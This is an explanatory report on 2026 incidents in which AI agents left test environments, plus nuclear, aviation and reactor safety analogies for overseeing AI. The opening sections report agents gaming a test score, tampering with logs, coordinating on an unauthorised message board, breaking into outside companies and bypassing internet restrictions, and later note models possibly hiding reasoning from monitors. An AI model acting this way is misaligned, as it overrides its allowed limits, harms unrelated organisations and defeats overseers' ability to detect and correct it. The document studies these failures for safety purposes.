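A serious failure in July 2026 gave people a chance to learn. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems when the agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents had reduced safeguards, and the main one involved was an unreleased research model.

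The companies have since revised parts of the story. For example, Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on other outside services. The main dates are fairly clear.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents begin communicating with one another through a shared system in a way the company had not expected |
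| Early July | Agents compromise that system, which causes an outage |
| 9 July | First recorded action of the campaign that reached Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's main systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an unknown party's AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |

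The first two entries come from OpenAI's technical report, and Dubach gives the dates of the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes the announcements. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack, and reported it to the police before knowing who was responsible. OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own eight days after Hugging Face had shut them out. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had also missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

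The agents gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, including the power to change its private source code. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its passwords and keys. It found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets it hosts. Hugging Face wanted AI to help its investigators review more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran a freely available Chinese model on its own computers.

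The agents appear to have been trying to get a better score on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, including by attempting to tamper with logs. It also reports that the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, though at least one refused to take part and called what another was doing malicious. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

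Anthropic had this problem too. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 computers, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

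### The pauses that followed

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside security tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents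 over the summer. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions bear on an objection to better detection methods. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that a developer that detects a dangerous model will carry on anyway, because a rival would otherwise catch up. Kokotajlo reports that this happened in several war games his organisation ran, in which the AI systems asked for more time to make their successors safe and the players acting as chief executives refused. In 2026 real chief executives did stop, at some commercial cost. But the pauses of known length lasted only weeks, and none required a company to give up a lead for good.

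### Two ways to read the incidents

On the reassuring reading, the failures were much like human ones, and people recovered faster. Nick Leeson went undetected for years and the typical workplace fraud for months, but Hugging Face shut the agents out four days after the first recorded action. It repaired the damage, the responsible company admitted its part, outsiders investigated, and both OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they worked. The agents had limited reach, and someone outside their developer's control could stop them. No lasting harm to the public came to light. Anyone who expects people to manage AI agents by trial and error can fairly count this as an example.

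On the other reading, treating these cases purely as security faults would repeat the mistake that worried Yudkowsky's reader. The agents had permission to take a test, and before anyone stopped them they attacked a company that had nothing to do with it. OpenAI had two months of warnings and didn't prevent the attack. Then in September, after OpenAI had paused, investigated and promised improvements, another agent got past its restrictions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports the researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

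The agents' apparent motive supports both readings. They seem to have had no wish to hurt anyone or escape human control, so they were probably much easier to stop than agents that did. But it is not very reassuring that an ordinary wish to do well in a test was enough to produce an attack. The incident shows that people can stop agents of this kind when they notice them, but it is little evidence of whether people could stop agents that plan for human intervention.

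Known AI incidents, like known frauds, are a biased sample because they include only the ones people detected. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. A more capable group of agents might do something similar without leaving traces as obvious, so if no incidents were reported in the year after the summer of 2026, it would be hard to tell whether none had happened.

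### Signs that people are learning enough

A change in who notices incidents would be a useful sign. In July, the victim noticed. If developers' own monitoring caught most later incidents, and caught them sooner even as models improved, that would suggest that smaller failures can teach enough beforehand. If victims, or people looking through old logs, kept finding incidents months later, that would be evidence against it. The number of reported incidents is a poor guide, because it rises both when agents misbehave more and when companies search harder.

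Companies could estimate how many AI incidents they have missed by using a method ecologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose a developer's monitors find 20 incidents and an outside audit of the same period finds 15, with 12 incidents on both lists. The audit found 12 of the developer's 20, or 60 per cent, so its 15 incidents are probably about 60 per cent of a total of 25. The two searches together found 23 and probably missed about two. If only three incidents were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 missed. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all incidents are equally easy to find. An agent that hid its actions well would evade both searches, so the true total could be higher.

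Developers could also plant failures. Anthropic's plan calls for testers who know all the safeguards to build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past those safeguards. If monitors catch 95 of 100 planted incidents, finding no real ones for several months is fairly reassuring, but much less so if they catch only 40. Anthropic cautions that failure by the testers is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many more ways than they can try. The planted model is also only as cunning as the testers can make it, which is a serious limit when the concern is a system cleverer than they are.

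The most direct evidence would be fixes that keep working in later models. Marks expects preparation to help to the extent that weaker systems resemble stronger ones, and each new model is a chance to check this. Before training one, a developer could publish a forecast of how often it will exceed its authority under the existing safeguards, then publish the result afterwards. Accurate forecasts over several generations would show that some of the developer's understanding carried over from one model to the next. So far, the events of 2026 suggest that fixes do not last, since the September incident followed the summer's repairs and the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had a similar fault. But these events cover only a few months, and OpenAI did find the fault in Astra before release.

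Developers also have to find out why a failure happened, and outsiders need to be able to check their explanation. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need far more. Investigators would have to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see what had caused the behaviour. One reader of the investigators' report wanted investigators to be as independent as those who investigate American air crashes, and suggested that the law should require this for sufficiently serious incidents.

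Such inquiries are a large part of why flying became safe. After a crash, investigators can examine the wreckage, work out the cause and have the fault corrected in every aircraft of the same type. This works because each crash leaves the investigators, other aircraft and other passengers unharmed. AI developers can still work this way with failures like the one in July, and what they learn would help with any later system that fails for the same reasons, but not with a fault that first appears in a system capable of preventing the inquiry.

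## How do people guard delegations whose failure they could not afford?

Crash inquiries work because people are left to hold them. Governments have known since the 1950s that a nuclear war might leave nobody to hold one, so they can't manage nuclear weapons the way an employer manages petty cash, by accepting the thefts that would cost too much to prevent.

### Always and never

A government with nuclear weapons wants them to work every time its leader orders their use, and never to launch or explode otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma in his 1992 book "Guarding the Guardians". Measures that help with one goal often hurt the other. A lock that stops a rogue officer from using a weapon will also stop a loyal one if an attack has killed whoever was supposed to send the code.

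The best-known safeguard is the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with an American nuclear weapon. To launch Minuteman missiles, two officers in a bunker must turn switches too far apart for one person to reach. A crew in a second bunker must do the same, and other crews can cancel a launch they think is unauthorised.

If one officer in 1,000 would launch without orders, and the two officers in a pair were independent, both would be willing in only one pair in a million. But about one pair in 500 would include at least one such officer. If that officer could persuade or force the other to help one time in 20, about one pair in 10,000 would launch without orders, a hundred times as many.

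In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American bombs on allied aircraft with a lone American sentry to guard them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes. But users who care more that a weapon always works when ordered can undermine a lock. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept its Minuteman codes set at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code.

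Only the president may order an American nuclear strike. This keeps thousands of officers from deciding for themselves, but the president, who has the most power, is exempt from the two-person rule and needs nobody else's agreement. President Eisenhower secretly made an exception to this sole authority, allowing some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system that, as Nielsen explains in *Which Future?* (2026), would have ensured a devastating strike even if the Soviet leadership were dead.

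### Near misses

These guards have failed many times without a nuclear explosion. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One completed most of its arming steps, and Parker Jones, an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single simple switch had prevented an explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a sentry in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and nuclear-armed fighters were heading for the runway when an officer drove out with his headlights flashing and stopped them.

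Nielsen counts at least two occasions when one person prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba, reportedly opposed firing a nuclear torpedo while American ships were trying to force the submarine to surface. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet warning centre, correctly reported an alert of five American missiles as a false alarm. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov's choice was decisive. Podvig thinks Soviet commanders would have waited for radar to confirm an attack.

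The political scientist Scott Sagan used cases like these in "The Limits of Safety" (1993) to compare two theories about organisations that run hazardous technology. Todd La Porte and others who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control thought such organisations could operate almost without error if leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly and backups covered each part that might fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in complex, fast-moving systems, some combination of small faults would eventually get past every safeguard. The lack of any accidental nuclear explosion seemed to support the first theory, but Sagan found so many near misses in the archives that he sided with Perrow.

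He also argued that a backup can add danger. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there to watch an early-warning radar station, so that commanders could tell whether a sudden silence meant an attack or a broken cable. If one of its bombs had exploded, the blast could have destroyed the station and looked like an attack, causing the kind of false alarm the bomber was meant to prevent. People may also check less carefully when they expect others to check. In 2007 an American bomber flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because several crews in turn had skipped inspections that would have revealed the warheads, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

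Defenders of redundancy can answer that at least one safeguard worked in each of these cases, and that a duty officer who doubts his computer counts as a safeguard. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed the known episodes in 2017 and thought prudent leaders and working controls explained the record better than luck.

Much of this dispute is about how close each near miss came. Suppose there were ten serious ones. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all ten was 90 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it was 35 per cent. Getting through them all is therefore only weak evidence that the risk was low, so historians have to judge, case by case, whether the remaining safeguards would have held. Sagan seems right that the safeguards failed more often than their designers intended, but Tertrais may still be right that the last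 ones were strong.

All these safeguards apply to people about as capable as their overseers. A launch officer who wanted to start a war would have to fool colleagues with the same training, and the locks on the bombs only have to stop people. The two-person rule depends on the officers having similar abilities. If a disloyal officer could win over a partner 19 times in 20, about one pair in 500 would launch, compared with one in 1,000 officers working alone. Adding a second approver could likewise increase the risk from an AI system that was much better at persuasion than its overseers.

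### Where one in a billion comes from

Regulators of aircraft and reactors state how rare a catastrophe has to be. For airliners, the limit is one in a billion per flight hour for each kind of system failure that could destroy the aircraft. According to the European regulators' guidance, serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth came from failures in the aircraft's systems. New designs were to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways of failing catastrophically, a number they admit they chose arbitrarily, and divided the allowed rate by 100 to get the limit for each.

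In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its safety goals on risks that people already bear. It decided that a nearby reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a person's chance of dying in an accident, and set a matching limit for cancer. Americans then had about a one-in-2,000 chance of accidental death each year, so a reactor could add at most one in 2 million. Engineers now use simpler targets that they can calculate. Serious damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and a large early release of radioactivity no more than once in 100,000 years.

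Neither method shows what chance of an irreversible failure people should accept. Regulators usually want bigger accidents to be rarer, but they are thinking of accidents that leave most of society intact. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, considers an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated chance is above one in 5,000 a year. If that limit fell in proportion to the rise in deaths, the limit for killing all eight billion people alive would be about one in 800 billion a year, a figure for which nobody could produce evidence.

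### Arguing for a number that nobody can test

Engineers can't observe failure rates this low in tests, so they calculate them from events they can observe. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years, each of its two backup generators fails to start 3 times in 100, and the crew fails to restore power in time one time in five. If these failures are independent, the core overheats in this way about once in 100,000 years. Engineers add up all the sequences they can think of and compare the total with the target.

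The sum leaves out sequences that nobody thought of, and it is wrong if the failures share a cause. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. Including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, at least five commercial reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is worse than the American target, although many of those years belong to older designs. Regulators could discover this only because society survives meltdowns.

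Aviation regulators also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is calculated to be. For software, they require more rigorous development and checking where a fault would do more harm, rather than a failure probability.

Even so, a manufacturer can misjudge which faults are catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a malfunction in new flight-control software on the 737 MAX, so it classed the malfunction as less than catastrophic and let the software rely on one sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Nielsen counts the MAX as evidence that aviation safety works, because the scandal cost Boeing billions, and notes that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years.

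### Thresholds for AI

In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung asked whether AI developers could use similar figures. A risk threshold might limit how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold would name something the model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Risk thresholds measure what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

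AI companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with policies meant to keep risk at an acceptable level. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. One criterion for including a risk is that its harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't say how low the probability of harm has to be.

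On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and companies could relax the limits as safeguards improved. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

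### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The burden of proof is on the developer, not on critics. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that aviation and nuclear power already use such reports, and think they could help both companies and governments regulate AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise tie the argument to a given context, so a case for a chatbot would not cover the same model running a power station.

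People who prepare a safety case can assume what they are supposed to prove. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had treated it as paperwork because they already believed an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

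Anthropic said in 2024 that it was probably impossible to guarantee an AI system's safety mathematically, and that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of this structure but states its main claims in words. For example, it says that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning seriously harmful aims that testers have missed, is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such aims is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If those phrases meant 2 per cent and 60 per cent, the remaining chance of catastrophe would be at most 0.8 per cent, and it could be lower because a model with such aims might never act on them. Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately, and concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as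 they grow.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because unexpected complexity at each new level of capability makes them hard to argue as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover this stage of training but not the use of the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further by requiring a safety review before a model moves from training to use by staff and then to release.

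The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure, in which a colleague looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. Any senior reviewer can then veto the run, and training pauses automatically if staff don't answer an urgent alert. The dissent addresses the Nimrod problem directly. Its value depends on whether colleagues feel free to object to a run that their employer badly wants, and the reviewers all work for that employer.

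### What the firms have promised, and who checks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February and relies on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some external review. Anthropic says an April revision gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The employee who led the rewrite explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had given the impression that Anthropic would pause whatever its rivals did. Critics quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* complain that the company has given up a unilateral commitment to stop if it can't show that the risk is acceptable.

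Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The leaders who decide therefore also bear the commercial cost of stopping.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it includes no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so each firm can decide who checks it and how.

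Governments have asked for little more. An executive order in June sought about a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Some rules are binding, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies Californian and European law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. None of these measures yet resembles a nuclear regulator, which can refuse a licence.

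### What could stand in for a record

Limiting what people delegate gives some assurance even without a track record, because a system can't damage what it can't reach. OpenAI now thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, until it can be done safely. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The main weakness of limits is that they make a system less useful, so its owners keep finding reasons to relax them. Tests by today's models also reveal little about whether a stronger model could get out.

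People can take more risk with a delegation that they can withdraw. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, which was possible because airlines had other aircraft. A hospital that had replaced its radiologists with an AI system couldn't withdraw the system so easily. It could test whether its staff could manage without the system by switching it off for a day each month. These drills wouldn't show whether a system with reasons to resist would let the staff switch it off for good.

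Outside verification reduces the need to trust the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access much like an employee's and would publish its findings. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company laptops and office space but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can require them to redact information in narrow categories but can't veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified. According to thezvi, METR has already questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report, though it agreed that the risk was low.

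Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse* identifies a remaining weakness: AI developers, unlike banks, decide who may check them and how much access each checker gets. A law could fix that, but it couldn't fix the harder problem that inspectors of a superhuman system might not understand what they were inspecting. Nielsen adds that watchers gain power over those they watch, and hopes that cryptography can help, for example by letting nuclear inspectors verify a warhead without learning its design.

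Understanding how a system works inside would be the most valuable evidence, because it could show what the system would do once it no longer needed to obey. Reactor engineers can establish from physics, without waiting for an accident, that in most reactors the chain reaction slows when the cooling water boils away. *Safety Cases* describes a similar approach for AI, which would involve analysing a finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. Research might one day make this possible.

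For now, developers mostly read the reasoning that models write down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI advises against showing this reasoning to automated graders during training, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to hide what it is doing. OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so this evidence may be weakest for the most capable models, where people need it most. Even experts who understand a system well can miss something important, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did.

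### The cost of refusing

People can also decline to delegate until the evidence is better, but that can do harm too. Germany closed reactors after Fukushima and burned more coal, and Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Refusing advanced AI could likewise mean later cures and slower growth. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine and the reduction of poverty. He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and hold back their models. That is a reason to delay particular steps, which would sacrifice fewer of the benefits than a permanent refusal.

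A firm or country that refuses alone may lose influence over those that don't. A News reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced the same difficulty when he left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb. According to Nielsen, he knew that leaving wouldn't change whether the Allies built one. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, which Nielsen credits with helping bring about the nuclear treaties. John Wheeler, who stayed, regretted only that the project hadn't finished the bomb sooner, because his brother had died fighting in Italy in 1944.
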